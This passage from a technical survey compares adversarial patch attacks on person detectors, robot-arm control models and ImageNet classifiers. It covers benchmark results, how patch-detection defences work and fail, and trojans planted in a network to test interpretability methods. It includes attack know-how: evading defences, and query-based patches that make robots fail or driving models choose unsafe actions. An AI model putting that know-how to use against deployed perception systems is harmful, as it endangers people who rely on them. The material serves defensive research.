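| OpenVLA-oft | Real world | 97.0% | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| $\pi_0$ | Simulation | 92.0% | 88.5% | 86.0% |
| $\pi_0$ | Real world | 92.0% | 89.0% | 83.5% |

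The new patch was clearly the strongest against relatives of the source model, but it did little harm to $\pi_0$. Its lead of 2.5 percentage points in the simulation case amounts to ten of 400 trials and could easily be chance. The $\pi_0$ results also have no blank patch for comparison, so some of the small drop may come from the patch hiding part of the view. On a real robot, the patch made each of three tasks fail in all three trials, but it was not compared with other patches there.

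In an ablation with a source model trained on real-world data, the full method left OpenVLA-oft with a success rate of 61.5%. Removing both feature terms raised the rate to 85.8%, about as high as under the best earlier attack. Removing only the contrastive term, which controls the direction of the feature change, gave 70.8%, and removing only the term for the size of the change gave 64.0%. Removing the attention loss, the semantic loss or the faint perturbations changed the rate by two points or less. This is good evidence that the feature terms, especially the contrastive term, cause most of the transfer between related models.

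### Do these losses make patches recognisable?

An intermediate-feature loss does not reward patches for showing something people can describe. Any pattern that disturbs the features enough satisfies the carpet-bombing loss. The Wasserstein loss may be more likely to produce recognisable patterns, because it moves features towards those of real pictures. If it did, the patterns would probably resemble the target class, so the patch would be coherent but not disguised. Labarbarie and colleagues measured how well their patches worked but did not ask people what they saw in them.

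In the robot experiments, the output losses produced the more recognisable patches. Some earlier attacks that Lu and colleagues compared produced textures that closely resemble the robot's gripper, while the UPA-RFAS patch shows no such object. Lu and colleagues think the resemblance is a sign that those patches depend too much on one robot and one model. The teddy bear in a patch by Thys and colleagues also made transfer harder. These are only a few patches, but they show that a recognisable object does not guarantee that a patch will transfer.

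Activations can help make a patch coherent, depending on how the loss uses them. The VGG16 penalty in *Seeing Isn't Believing* keeps the patch's activations close to those of an ordinary picture, which is where the patch gets its coherence.

An attacker could also combine this section's two ideas, using a generator to keep the patch recognisable and an intermediate-feature loss to make it transfer. A similar attack exists for faint perturbations. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a generator trained to change a classifier's features as much as possible had an average success rate of 75.1%, the highest of seven generator-based attacks. That generator produces perturbations, not pictures of objects, so it is unknown whether a naturalistic patch would have the same advantage.

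## Attack strength and detection by defences compared

Casper and colleagues found that a generator helped against an ImageNet classifier they had full access to. On person detectors, pixel-space patches did better in most comparisons. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, a benchmark by Zheng, Sun and colleagues, contains the largest of these comparisons and also measures how well defences work against each kind of patch.

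### The benchmark

The benchmark covers 13 attack methods and 11 detectors. Eight of the methods provide one patch per detector and the other five provide six in total, giving 94 patches. Zheng and colleagues pasted each patch into 1,000 photographs from two public collections, INRIA Person and MS COCO, producing 94,000 images. Most of the patches hide people from the detector, and a copy is placed on every person in the picture. A few make the detector report a person where there is none.

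The paper singles out five methods for closer study. AdvPatch is the pixel-space method of Thys and colleagues. T-SEA also optimises pixels, but randomly alters the pictures, the detector and the patch during training to improve transfer. TC-EGA is the generator-based method for printing cloth. GNAP, by Hu and colleagues, and DM-NAP, by Lin and colleagues, are the naturalistic dog patches. Without any patch, the detectors average 92.70% AP for people.

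| Method | What the attacker searches | AP without defence |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | Pixels | 33.89% |
| T-SEA | Pixels | 36.57% |
| TC-EGA | A generator trained for the attack, then its latent | 44.41% |
| DM-NAP | The latent of a frozen diffusion model | 71.23% |
| GNAP | The latent of a frozen GAN | 73.48% |

The two pixel-space patches lower AP by 56 to 59 points, and the two naturalistic patches by only 19 to 21. Other studies find the same order, but the gap here is probably too large. When Lin and colleagues tested nine detectors, each with a diffusion patch made for it, AP averaged 21%, compared with 73% for random noise and 66% for an unoptimised generated picture, on a scale where AP without a patch is 100%. The benchmark's version of DM-NAP leaves about 77% on that scale, so it lowered AP less than the unoptimised picture did in the original tests. The different photographs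 may explain part of this, but the reproduced patches may also have been weak. The 94 patches include no blank or unoptimised picture for comparison.

A second comparison, by Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, does include such controls. They measured mean average precision over all object classes in MS COCO. They made the AdvPatch patch for one version of YOLO and a naturalistic patch, NPAP, for another, so the fairest test is on the two detectors that neither patch was made for.

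| Patch | SSD | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | 56.9% | 47.0% |
| White | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| NPAP | 45.7% | 39.8% |
| AdvPatch | 37.5% | 33.6% |

The naturalistic pattern lowers the score about 6 points more than the white patch does, and the pixel-space pattern lowers it 12 to 15 points more. The pixel-space patch is still clearly stronger, but its effect is about twice as large, not three times.

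Lin and colleagues' results also favour pixel-space optimisation. A patch that Thys and colleagues had made for YOLOv2 alone lowered average AP across the nine detectors to 19.9%. The nine diffusion patches were slightly weaker, lowering it to 21.1%, even though each was tested only on the detector it was made for.

### Generator or naturalness?

TC-EGA uses a generator, but its AP is much closer to that of the pixel-space patches than to that of the dog patches, so pixel-space attacks cannot simply be ranked above generator-based ones. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* tests this more directly by comparing the full method with versions that lack one of its parts. The table shows YOLOv2's AP.

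| Pattern | AP |
|---|---|
| Random colours | 96.3% |
| Repeating texture, pixels optimised directly | 66.4% |
| Repeating texture, trained generator with random latents | 47.0% |
| Repeating texture, trained generator and latent search (TC-EGA) | 36.2% |
| Single patch by Thys and colleagues | 35.2% |
| The same patch tiled and cropped at random | 82.7% |

Among the repeating textures, those from the generator are far stronger than the one made by optimising pixels. TC-EGA nearly matches the single patch even though its task is harder, since any piece cut from the cloth has to work. The single patch loses most of its effect under that condition.

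A generator therefore doesn't have to weaken an attack. However, the TC-EGA generator was trained only to attack, while both dog patches also have to look natural.

Requiring a patch to look natural usually weakens the attack even without a generator, as it did for the pixel-space patches of Guesmi and colleagues. It also weakened the generator-based patches of Claudel and colleagues. Naturalness therefore appears to be the main cause of the weakness, with frozen generators being one way of imposing it.

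### How defences find and remove patches

Most defences against patches first look for the patch and then paint over it. Zheng and colleagues found that the paint matters little. Filling the area with black worked slightly better than grey, and reconstructing the background had mixed results. Finding the patch is the hard part, and defences look for different clues:

| Defence | What it looks for |
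|---|---|
| SAC | Pixels that a segmentation network, trained on adversarial patches, marks as part of one |
| Adyolo | Objects of an extra class, "patch", added to a YOLO detector |
| NAPGuard | Patches found by a separate detector, trained on a collection of 25 patch types |
| PAD | Areas whose content does not fit their surroundings |
| NutNet | Areas that a network trained to reproduce clean pictures reproduces badly |
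| DIFFender | Areas that a text-guided diffusion model identifies as adversarial |

The benchmark includes three more defences that look for general signs of a patch. LGS looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, Jedi looks for areas of high entropy (widely varied pixel values), and Zmask looks for unusually strong activations inside the network. These defences are suited to detecting patches that have rough textures or cause strong activations.

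A defence can protect the detector even when its mask overlaps poorly with the patch. Overlap is usually scored by intersection over union, as it is for detectors' boxes. For a 1,000-pixel patch, a 4,000-pixel mask that contains the whole patch removes it completely but scores 0.25. A 250-pixel mask inside the patch gets the same score but leaves three quarters of the patch in place. In the benchmark, NAPGuard located patches best, but NutNet gave the highest average AP after defence, at 76.5%. PAD reached 76.1%, but it takes about 30 seconds per image and often mistook people for patches in photographs of printed patches.

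Certified defences guarantee robustness, but only under assumptions about the number and size of patches. ObjectSeeker, for example, hides different parts of the image in turn so that at least some versions no longer contain the patch. The guarantee comes with lower detection accuracy. With one T-SEA patch in the image, YOLOv3 reached an AP of 69% with ObjectSeeker and 87% with NutNet.

The wavelet defence of Zhang and colleagues measures contrast at several levels of detail and blurs every area where the contrast exceeds a threshold at any level. The threshold doubles from one level to the next because the transform also doubles the values of flat areas. For a small, distant person, the coarser levels may pick up the outline of the body, causing the defence to blur the whole figure. The defence therefore runs the detector on four versions of the image, using zero to three levels, and merges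 the detections.

### What the defences recover

The next table gives the AP for people after each of six defences.

| Patch | None | SAC | PAD | Adyolo | NAPGuard | DIFFender | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 33.9% | 52.4% | 68.4% | 57.3% | 74.4% | 51.6% | 72.3% |
| T-SEA | 36.6% | 48.8% | 73.6% | 56.3% | 79.2% | 47.6% | 68.0% |
| TC-EGA | 44.4% | 58.8% | 72.8% | 64.3% | 68.2% | 60.0% | 80.2% |
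| DM-NAP | 71.2% | 71.4% | 84.6% | 72.2% | 74.0% | 72.1% | 81.3% |
| GNAP | 73.5% | 73.5% | 83.2% | 75.5% | 81.3% | 67.5% | 80.5% |

The defences raise AP by an average of 29 points against AdvPatch, but by only 5 against DM-NAP and 3 against GNAP. Even so, the pixel-space patches usually remain the stronger attack. The only exception is with NAPGuard, where DM-NAP leaves AP 0.4 points lower than AdvPatch does. An attacker who wants to hide a person from these detectors would still do better with an unnatural-looking patch, unless somebody is likely to notice it.

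Defences gain less against naturalistic patches partly because these patches are weaker and leave less to recover. A perfect defence could gain 59 points against AdvPatch but only 19 against GNAP. A fairer measure is the gain as a share of the AP that the patches removed. The following figures, calculated from the benchmark's results, pool the two pixel-space patches and, separately, the two naturalistic ones.

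| Defence | Share recovered, AdvPatch and T-SEA | Share recovered, DM-NAP and GNAP |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 27% | 0% |
| Adyolo | 38% | 7% |
| NAPGuard | 72% | 26% |
| DIFFender | 25% | −13% |
| NutNet | 61% | 42% |
| PAD | 62% | 57% |

PAD handles both kinds of patch almost equally well, and NutNet has only a moderate gap. The gap is much larger for SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard, the three defences trained on examples of patches. SAC almost never finds the GAN patch, with an overlap score of 0.07%, so its failure is not an effect of the scale. DIFFender's figure is negative because it lowers AP on clean photographs by 6.2 points, about the same amount as it loses on GNAP.

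A test by Lin and colleagues seems to contradict the ranking after defence. They used SAC to protect YOLOv2:

| Patch | AP without SAC | AP with SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | 2.7% | 24.5% |
| Hu and colleagues | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| Diffusion patch | 11.6% | 11.6% |

In this test, the defence reverses the order. Both results can hold, because the naturalistic patches here were already strong without the defence, which left only a small gap to reverse. The test covers one detector and one defence. Lin and colleagues suspect that SAC failed because its training patches all looked like noise.

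Camouflage clothing is another example, this time without a frozen generator. Zhang and colleagues rendered people in two kinds of adversarial clothing, one with an unrestricted repeating texture and one limited to four camouflage colours. On an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, the unrestricted texture was the stronger attack, with an AP of 29% against 40% for the camouflage. When they added the wavelet defence and optimised both patterns again, the camouflage was stronger, with an AP of 55% against 70% for the unrestricted texture. On a second detector, FCOS, the camouflage was stronger with and without the defence, but the defence again recovered much less AP for the camouflage (13 points) than for the unrestricted texture (37 points). Restricting the colours also limits the contrast, which this defence uses as its cue.

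Attackers who know a defence can also optimise their patches to get past it, and in the benchmark this substantially weakened many of the defences.

### High frequencies or unfamiliar patches?

Zheng and colleagues plotted the frequency content of the five kinds of patch and found little difference between naturalistic and other patches at high frequencies. They therefore reject an explanation from earlier work for why defences fail, which held that defences can detect pixel-space patches by their high-frequency detail but miss naturalistic patches because their detail resembles that of their surroundings.

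The plots are weak evidence, however. They count how many Fourier coefficients have each strength, and label the weak ones "high frequency" and the strong ones "low frequency". The count doesn't show which frequency each coefficient belongs to. For example, a picture made of four waves with strengths 8, 4, 2 and 1, from broadest to finest, is smooth, and one with strengths 1, 2, 4 and 8 is grainy, but both have the same count. The wavelet measurements of Zhang and colleagues measure each scale separately, and show stronger fine contrast in pixel-space patches than in pieces of ordinary photographs. That comparison left out naturalistic patches, so it doesn't settle the question either.

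The group's explanation is that the defences have not seen enough patches like the naturalistic ones. To support this, they measured the Fréchet Inception Distance between clean images and each attack. The table gives their results for patches made against two of the detectors.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN, distance to clean | Faster R-CNN, distance to AdvPatch | YOLOv2, distance to clean | YOLOv2, distance to AdvPatch |
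|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 91 | 0 | 101 | 0 |
| T-SEA | 102 | 57 | 68 | 63 |
| TC-EGA | 127 | 68 | 199 | 142 |
| GNAP | 159 | 149 | 100 | 97 |
| DM-NAP | 156 | 152 | 198 | 196 |

AdvPatch, T-SEA and TC-EGA lie close together for Faster R-CNN, and the two naturalistic patches lie far from them. A defence trained on the first three would therefore be unlikely to recognise the other two. The naturalistic patches are also further from the clean images than the others, so they do not seem to evade detection by resembling clean photographs.

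TC-EGA is an exception on YOLOv2. Its patch does not look natural, but it is far from all the others and gets past defences well. With NAPGuard in place, AP was 47% under TC-EGA, 56% under DM-NAP, 68% under AdvPatch and 73% under T-SEA. These figures partly reflect how strong each patch was before the defence, but they fit the idea that unfamiliarity matters more than naturalness. The distances are a rough guide, since each is based on a single patch per attack and detector.

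Retraining is better evidence because it changes the defence's training data. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on 60% of their images and tested them on the rest. The table shows the AP with NAPGuard.

| Patch | Original NAPGuard | Retrained NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 78.5% | 85.1% |
| T-SEA | 83.6% | 86.3% |
| TC-EGA | 68.5% | 85.3% |
| GNAP | 79.0% | 85.4% |
| DM-NAP | 71.4% | 85.7% |
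| AdvCloak, left out of the retraining | 52.2% | 73.2% |
| AdvTshirt, left out of the retraining | 50.2% | 70.9% |

After retraining, naturalistic patches were no harder to handle than the others, so nothing about a natural look, including its frequency content, is likely to prevent detection. The variety of the training data also mattered. When the group retrained NAPGuard on Apricot, an older collection of about 1,000 images, its AP under AdvCloak fell from 52% to 44%.

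A universal patch is one fixed picture, so a defence trained on photographs containing it may learn to recognise only that patch. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) trained simple classifiers to separate clean images from images with one patch. With features from a VGG16 network, the classifiers recognised the same patch on new COCO photographs with 97% to 100% accuracy. On other patches, features from a vision transformer generalised better than those from VGG16, so good results on familiar patches did not show which detector would work best on new ones.

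The benchmark's two left-out attacks test new patches, and AP rose by about 21 points for both, but both are ordinary pixel-space attacks. The retraining shows that a defence can learn to find a known naturalistic patch, but not whether it would find a new one, such as a flower after training on dogs. Because a generator can produce many different pictures, detection of new patches matters more for defenders than the results on the known dogs.

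### A diffusion patch against robots

The benchmark's ranking does not carry over to every task. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, attack models that control robot arms with a method called DURA. It starts from an ordinary picture, adds noise to its latent up to half the maximum level, and removes the noise with a frozen diffusion model in 200 steps. After each step, it moves the latent towards a patch that makes the robot carry out a chosen action, such as standing still. To keep the result natural, the program also records the latents $z_t^{anc}$ from denoising the same picture without an attack, and before each step mixes them into the current latent $z_t^{adv}$:

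$$z_t^{mix} = 0.8\, z_t^{adv} + 0.2\, z_t^{anc}$$

An attacker with full access to the model uses gradients to choose the direction of each update. An attacker who can only query the model tries up to 2,048 noisy versions of the latent per update and weights the noise in each by the resulting loss, much as Lapid and colleagues did with a GAN.

The paper compares DURA with TMA, a pixel-space attack with the same kind of goal. The table gives the share of simulated tasks that the robot failed. For OpenVLA, the group made one patch using a model trained in simulation and another using a model trained with real-world recordings.

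| Patch | OpenVLA, simulation | OpenVLA, real world | $\pi_0$-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary picture | 39.5% | 39.5% | 20.8% |
| TMA, with gradients | 99.8% | 86.6% | 58.0% |
| DURA, with gradients | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA, queries only | 42.3% | 39.3% | 31.3% |
| DURA, queries only | 86.0% | 79.3% | 100% |

With gradients, the two methods are practically tied in the first column, both near the maximum. UADA, another pixel-space attack, also reached 100% in both OpenVLA columns, but it needs to know the correct action for every picture. On OpenVLA, DURA therefore clearly outperforms pixel-space attacks only when the attacks rely on queries.

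In this setting, the pixel-space baseline, TMA, hardly works. On OpenVLA it causes about as many failures as an ordinary picture. Han and colleagues had to adapt TMA to the setting themselves, so a better query-based attack on pixels might close some of the gap. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* optimises pixels with the same type of gradient estimate. Its patches made driving models recommend a chosen unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, up from 4% to 6% without a patch. Each patch took a small fraction of the more than 200,000 queries that DURA needs. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but pixel-space search with queries can evidently succeed.

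DURA's advantage also depends on the number of queries. In one experiment on OpenVLA, DURA caused a failure rate of 49% with 128 queries per update, barely above the pixel-space attack's 40% to 48%. With 2,048 queries, DURA reached 100%, while the pixel-space attack did not improve.

Han and colleagues judged naturalness with six computed measures and no human raters. On these measures, DURA came closest to the unaltered scenes, though one of them, total variation, reflects smoothness rather than coherence. DURA also withstood all three defences they tried (JPEG compression, coarser colours and added noise), with failure rates of at least 90%. None of these defences is designed to detect patches, so the study provides little evidence on whether a diffusion patch is harder to detect than a pixel-space one.

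### Why the rankings conflict

Every picture that a generator $G$ can draw is also an array of pixels. For patches of the same size and the same attack loss $L$, the best possible pixel-space patch is therefore at least as strong as the best generated one:

$$\min_p L(p) \;\leq\; \min_z L(G(z))$$

If a generated patch nevertheless wins on that loss, the pixel-space search has stopped short of the best patch. Some made-up losses show how the ranking can change:

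| | Pixels | Latent |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible loss | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Loss reached with gradients and many steps | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Loss reached with a limited number of queries | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The latent search has a worse optimum but gets closer to it when information is scarce. This matches much of the evidence:

| Task | Attacker's access | Stronger patches |
|---|---|---|
| Person detectors | Gradients | Pixel-space |
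| Person detectors | Queries | Latent search in a GAN |
| Robot control | Gradients | Tied or diffusion, depending on the model |
| Robot control | Queries | Diffusion |
| ImageNet, disguised patches, known network | Gradients | Generator |
| ImageNet, unfiltered patches, other networks | Gradients | Pixel-space |

The two ImageNet rows come from Casper and colleagues and from Labarbarie and colleagues. Much of their disagreement is probably due to their different ways of selecting and scoring patches. The inequality above does not apply to comparisons that discard undisguised patches. It also does not apply to transfer, because the strongest patch for one network may not be the strongest for another.

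The task may also matter. A patch that attacks a classifier has to produce one chosen label, and a generator trained on ImageNet starts with pictures full of features that ImageNet classifiers respond to. A patch that hides a person has to suppress detections, and a picture of a dog has no obvious advantage for that. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and it would not account for the robot results.

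Pavlitskaya and colleagues report that the TnT attack of Doan and colleagues had up to three times the success rate of LaVAN, a pixel-space attack. That ratio fits the noise-like patches from TnT's retrained generator, not the much larger flower patches, so it is not evidence that natural-looking patches are more effective.

Patch size can affect measured attack strength as much as the choice of method. On one set of tasks, Han and colleagues found that enlarging their patch from 2% to 5% of the image raised the failure rate from 77% to 99%. Two attacks could easily look equal at 5% even if one is much stronger at 2%.

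Even the same patch can get very different scores in different papers. Lin and colleagues report an AP of 2.7% for the YOLOv2 patch by Thys and colleagues, while *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* reports 35.2%. Both used the INRIA test photographs and took the detector's output on clean pictures as the reference. The control score was also lower in the first study, where random noise left YOLOv2 with an AP of 75.5%, than in the second, where random colours left it with 96.3%. The patches may have differed in size or placement. The 32.5-point difference between the two patch scores is larger than most of the gaps between methods, so the methods cannot be ranked by comparing figures from separate papers.

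### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair test would use the same model, photographs, attack goal, patch area, placement, random transformations and penalties for every method. When Zhu and colleagues removed the total variation penalty from their attack, Faster R-CNN's score rose from 29.3% to 37.8%, a larger change than the gap between AdvPatch and the naturalistic patch on that detector. Each method should get the same number of restarts and either the same number of queries or the same computing time. Its step size should be tuned separately, because a good step size for a latent is rarely good for pixels. Researchers would also have to apply any filter for disguise to all the patches.

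To separate the effect of the generator from the effect of looking natural, the test needs four kinds of patch:

| | No demand for realism | Natural-looking |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | AdvPatch, T-SEA | Patches optimised towards a chosen picture |
| Generator | TC-EGA, retrained TnT generator | GNAP, DM-NAP, DURA |

The benchmark's five main methods cover three of the four combinations of pixel-space or generator-based attacks with unconstrained or natural-looking patches, omitting natural-looking pixel-space patches. Guesmi and colleagues also covered three, but omitted unconstrained generators. In a comparison of all four, human ratings would show how much attack strength each method gives up for the same degree of naturalness. Controls should include a blank patch and, for each natural-looking patch, the image its optimisation started from.

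A defence's training set should contain patches of all four kinds, and its test set should contain new patches of each kind with new subjects. Otherwise a defence can do well by memorising a few dozen pictures, and an attacker can defeat it by generating a patch of a different animal.

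## Whether coherent patches explain the model

Universal patches may also help researchers find out what a model has learned, which is the main reason Casper and colleagues made their feature-level patches. An optimised patch can expose mistakes that a set of test photographs misses because nobody thought to include the right kind of scene. Researchers then have to turn the patch into a statement about the model, such as "it takes coloured balls beside a bee as a sign of a fly". This is much easier if the patch shows something a person can describe.

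### From the patch to the explanation

The argument from the patch to such a statement has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The patch makes the network classify pictures of bees as flies.
2. A person who looks at the patch sees coloured balls.
3. Therefore, the network associates coloured balls with flies.

Anyone with access to the network can check the first premise. The second depends on the patch, and holds more often for generator-based patches than for pixel-space ones. But the conclusion also requires the unstated assumption that the network responds to the same thing in the patch that the person notices. Casper and colleagues point out that a patch might instead work through "hidden motifs". This is a realistic worry because Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks use patterns that mean nothing to people.

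Suppose a patch raises the score for "fly" by 6, of which the balls contribute 1 and a faint texture between them contributes 5. The patch contains balls and raises the score, but explaining the increase by the balls misses most of the effect. Universality shows that the effect does not depend on one background, but testing the patch on more photographs would not show which part of it causes the effect, because the balls and the texture are present every time.

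A patch can also contain an object because of how it was made, for reasons unrelated to the attacked model. The dog in the patch by Guesmi and colleagues came from the picture they chose, and an object in a disguised patch may be there only to satisfy the entropy term. Casper and colleagues avoided the second problem by leaving out the disguise terms when they used patches to study the network, but the generator still favours the kinds of object it learned to draw.

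People and networks may also interpret the same image differently. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed data from an earlier study that had found similarities between people and networks, and ran five new experiments. They found only weak agreement between people and networks on what adversarial images show, and it depended heavily on how the experimenters had generated and selected the images.

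### Copy/paste attacks

Casper and colleagues test an explanation by replacing the patch with a natural picture of the supposed feature, which they call a copy/paste attack. If the coloured balls matter, an ordinary photograph of something with coloured discs should have a similar effect, even without the patch's optimised texture. They first make several patches for one pair of classes and look for motifs that resemble real objects. They then paste photographs of those objects into pictures of the first class.

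For bees and flies, they chose a traffic light. In their main example, the network classified a photograph as a bee with 55% confidence, then as a fly with 97% confidence after they pasted in the traffic light. In another test, a blue object could make the network classify an Indian elephant as an African one.

The published examples are a favourable selection. For each attack, the group tried up to ten natural pictures and tested them on 50 photographs. They showed the six photographs on which the target's confidence had risen most, and averaged the confidences over only those six. The attack could have worked on just those six, a success rate of 12%, so readers cannot tell from the examples how often it works. Trying several pictures also makes lucky successes more likely. If each unrelated picture had a hypothetical 10% chance of working, at least one of ten would work 65% of the time.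 Pictures of unrelated objects, selected in the same way, would be a useful control.

The bee is also a fairly easy case, because the network was already unsure about the photograph and flies look similar to bees. The group also tried the reverse combination, pasting bees into pictures of traffic lights to make the network output "fly". They did not limit this attack to ten pictures, and their 2023 paper describes it as unsuccessful.

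Even a successful copy/paste attack may show only that the network associates traffic lights with flies when a bee is in the picture. The group also optimised whole images to activate the network's output for "fly", and found little in them that resembled a traffic light. It is also unclear whether the coloured discs, the dark casing or the upright shape of the traffic light matters. Separating these properties would require altered pictures, for example with the lamps painted over.

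A failed attack is harder to interpret. The explanation may be wrong, or the feature may matter but appear in the patch in an exaggerated form that no photograph matches.

### Searching natural pictures automatically

Choosing pictures by hand is slow and depends on the researcher's imagination. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, introduced a method that does it automatically, called Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings (SNAFUE). In the version described in 2023, the program works as follows:

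1. Make ten feature-level patches for a source class and a target class.
2. Pass them through the attacked network and record the activations just before the final layer.
3. Do the same for 265,457 natural pictures.
4. Find the 300 natural pictures whose activations are most similar to those of any patch, leaving out pictures for which the target is among the network's ten most likely classes.
5. Paste these 300 into photographs of the source class and keep the ten that raise the target's confidence most.

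Before comparing activations, the program gives more weight to successful patches and to activations that the patches have in common. If activation $j$ has mean $m_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$ across the patches, its weight is

$$w_j = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{s_j}{m_j}\right)$$

With three patches, activations of 2, 2 and 2 get a weight of 1, and activations of 1, 2 and 3 get a weight of 0.5. Activations of 0, 0 and 6 get a weight of 0, because only one patch produced any activation. The weighting reduces the influence of accidental details in a single patch, but a hidden pattern that all ten patches share would still count.

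In 2023, Casper and colleagues used SNAFUE on a ResNet18 to reproduce all nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet networks that they knew of. They found working pictures for each attack, usually with features similar to those people had found. They then ran 5,000 attacks between classes that the network tends to confuse, and 100 attacks to make it classify photographs of clothing as something from road traffic, such as a street sign. The table shows the share of natural pictures that produced the target class on at least half of the source photographs.

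| Attack | Pictures tested | Share that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Similar classes, SNAFUE | 50,000 | 6.9% |
| Similar classes, pieces of real pictures of the target class | Control | 10.4% |
| Clothing to traffic, SNAFUE | 1,000 | 0.1% |

In the control for the copy/paste test, even pieces of real pictures of the target class passed only about one time in ten, so failing the test is weak evidence against an explanation.

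The clothing experiment gives the most direct evidence about hidden patterns. The program picked 1,000 natural pictures that the network represented similarly to the synthetic patches. The synthetic patches usually worked on more than half of the photographs, but only one of the natural pictures did. Whatever made the patches effective was mostly missing from the natural pictures. Either hidden patterns or exaggerated versions of visible features would explain this.

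When SNAFUE succeeds, its results are often easy to describe. Pictures of cats made the network classify envelopes as cartons, and pictures of young children made it classify tandem bicycles as tricycles. The researchers attribute both errors to biases in the training photographs. In other cases, the ten pictures share too many features to tell which one caused the error. One set, which made the network classify one breed of brown dog as another, contained brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass.

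### Twelve planted associations

A copy/paste attack can support an explanation, but it cannot reveal whether people usually arrive at the right one. For that, researchers need a network with associations that they already know. In 2023, Casper and colleagues planted 12 of them in a ResNet50 by continuing its training on ImageNet pictures, some of which they had altered or mislabelled. Each planted association, or trojan, links a trigger to a randomly chosen class. There were four of each type:

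| Type | Trigger | Example | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | One fixed small picture | A smiley makes any picture a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | The whole picture repainted in a certain style | Elephant skin makes any picture an "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | Any object of a certain kind | A fork makes any picture a "cicada" | 31–43% |

The group then used nine methods to make pictures that might reveal the triggers. Each method produced 100 pictures per trojan, and the group kept the ten with the best loss. For each method, 100 people looked at these pictures and chose which of eight options the pictures resembled, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods together.

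The nine methods included the pixel-space patch of Brown and colleagues, with a total variation penalty, and the two feature-level attacks, one with a frozen generator and one with a fine-tuned generator. SNAFUE supplied natural photographs. TABOR is an earlier method designed to recover small backdoor triggers.

The other four methods optimise an image to activate a single unit of the network, either the output for the target class or a unit in the layer before it. Two of them represent the image as a sum of waves (the Fourier parametrisation). The other two use a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. The search optimises the CPPN's weights afresh for each image, without any training on photographs.

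The next table shows how often people chose the correct trigger. The averages by type are calculated from the published results for each trojan.

| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Fourier, inner units | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Fourier, target output | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| CPPN, inner units | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
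| CPPN, target output | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixel-space patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Feature-level patch, frozen generator | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Feature-level patch, fine-tuned generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The two generator variants and SNAFUE did better than pixel-space patches on average, but no method helped people choose correctly more than half the time. None of the methods worked for the style trojans, which is partly to be expected because a patch covers only a small area and cannot change the style of a whole image.

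The generator's advantage over pixel-space optimisation comes almost entirely from the natural features. The two methods are practically tied on patch trojans, at 51% and 48%. One possible reason is that a patch trojan always uses the same small picture, whose pattern a pixel search can partly rebuild, while natural features such as forks and apples vary in appearance, and a generator trained on photographs has already learned what such objects look like. BigGAN's training classes include cheeseburgers and bagels, which probably helped with the triggers "sandwich" and "donut". Flaws involving things unlike the generator's training pictures might be harder to find this way.

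The results also vary greatly between trojans of the same type. People recognised the fork 90% of the time from pixel-space patches but only 1% of the time from the fine-tuned generator. For the sandwich, the figures were 3% and 100%. Because there were only 12 trojans, a different set of triggers could easily change the ranking of methods with similar averages.

### Smooth, coherent and relevant pictures

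The Fourier images did no better than guessing, even though this way of storing an image favours broad shapes over fine detail. Smoothness alone is therefore not enough. The comparison with the CPPN is fairly clean for the two versions that activate the target output, since they share the same goal and differ mainly in how they store the image. People were right 12% of the time with the Fourier version and 37% with the CPPN. (The software failed to produce some of the images for inner units, so those two rows are less informative.)

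For the patch trojans, CPPN images that activated the target output were the most helpful, ahead of every method that used a generator, so a useful picture does not require a generator trained on photographs. This agrees with Fort and Whitaker's results and adds evidence from people who were given a question to answer.

The SNAFUE results show that coherence is not sufficient either. SNAFUE's pictures are real photographs, which are coherent and naturalistic, yet people did worse with them than with images from the frozen generator. The difference was largest for the patch trojans (29% against 51%), whose triggers included a green star and one particular picture of a strawberry. A search through existing photographs can only return what the collection contains, but even when the researchers added the four patch triggers to the collection, SNAFUE put the right one among its ten pictures in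 only two of the four cases.

Some coherent pictures misled people. Only 1% of people correctly identified the fork from the fine-tuned generator's pictures. If 100 people guessed at random among eight options, the chance that at most one would be right is about 1 in 40,000, so a score this low means that the pictures led people towards wrong answers. A researcher can see that a noisy pixel-space patch shows nothing recognisable, but may confidently draw the wrong conclusion from a clear picture of the wrong object.

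Multiple-choice questions can also make a method look better than it is. TABOR's pictures resembled random noise, but 47% of people still correctly chose the strawberry, perhaps because the noise matched its colours better than those of the other options. A similar match may explain why 49% chose the strawberry correctly from the pixel-space patches. Casper and colleagues also warn that ordinary flaws may be much harder to find than these triggers, because training on altered pictures creates unusually strong associations.

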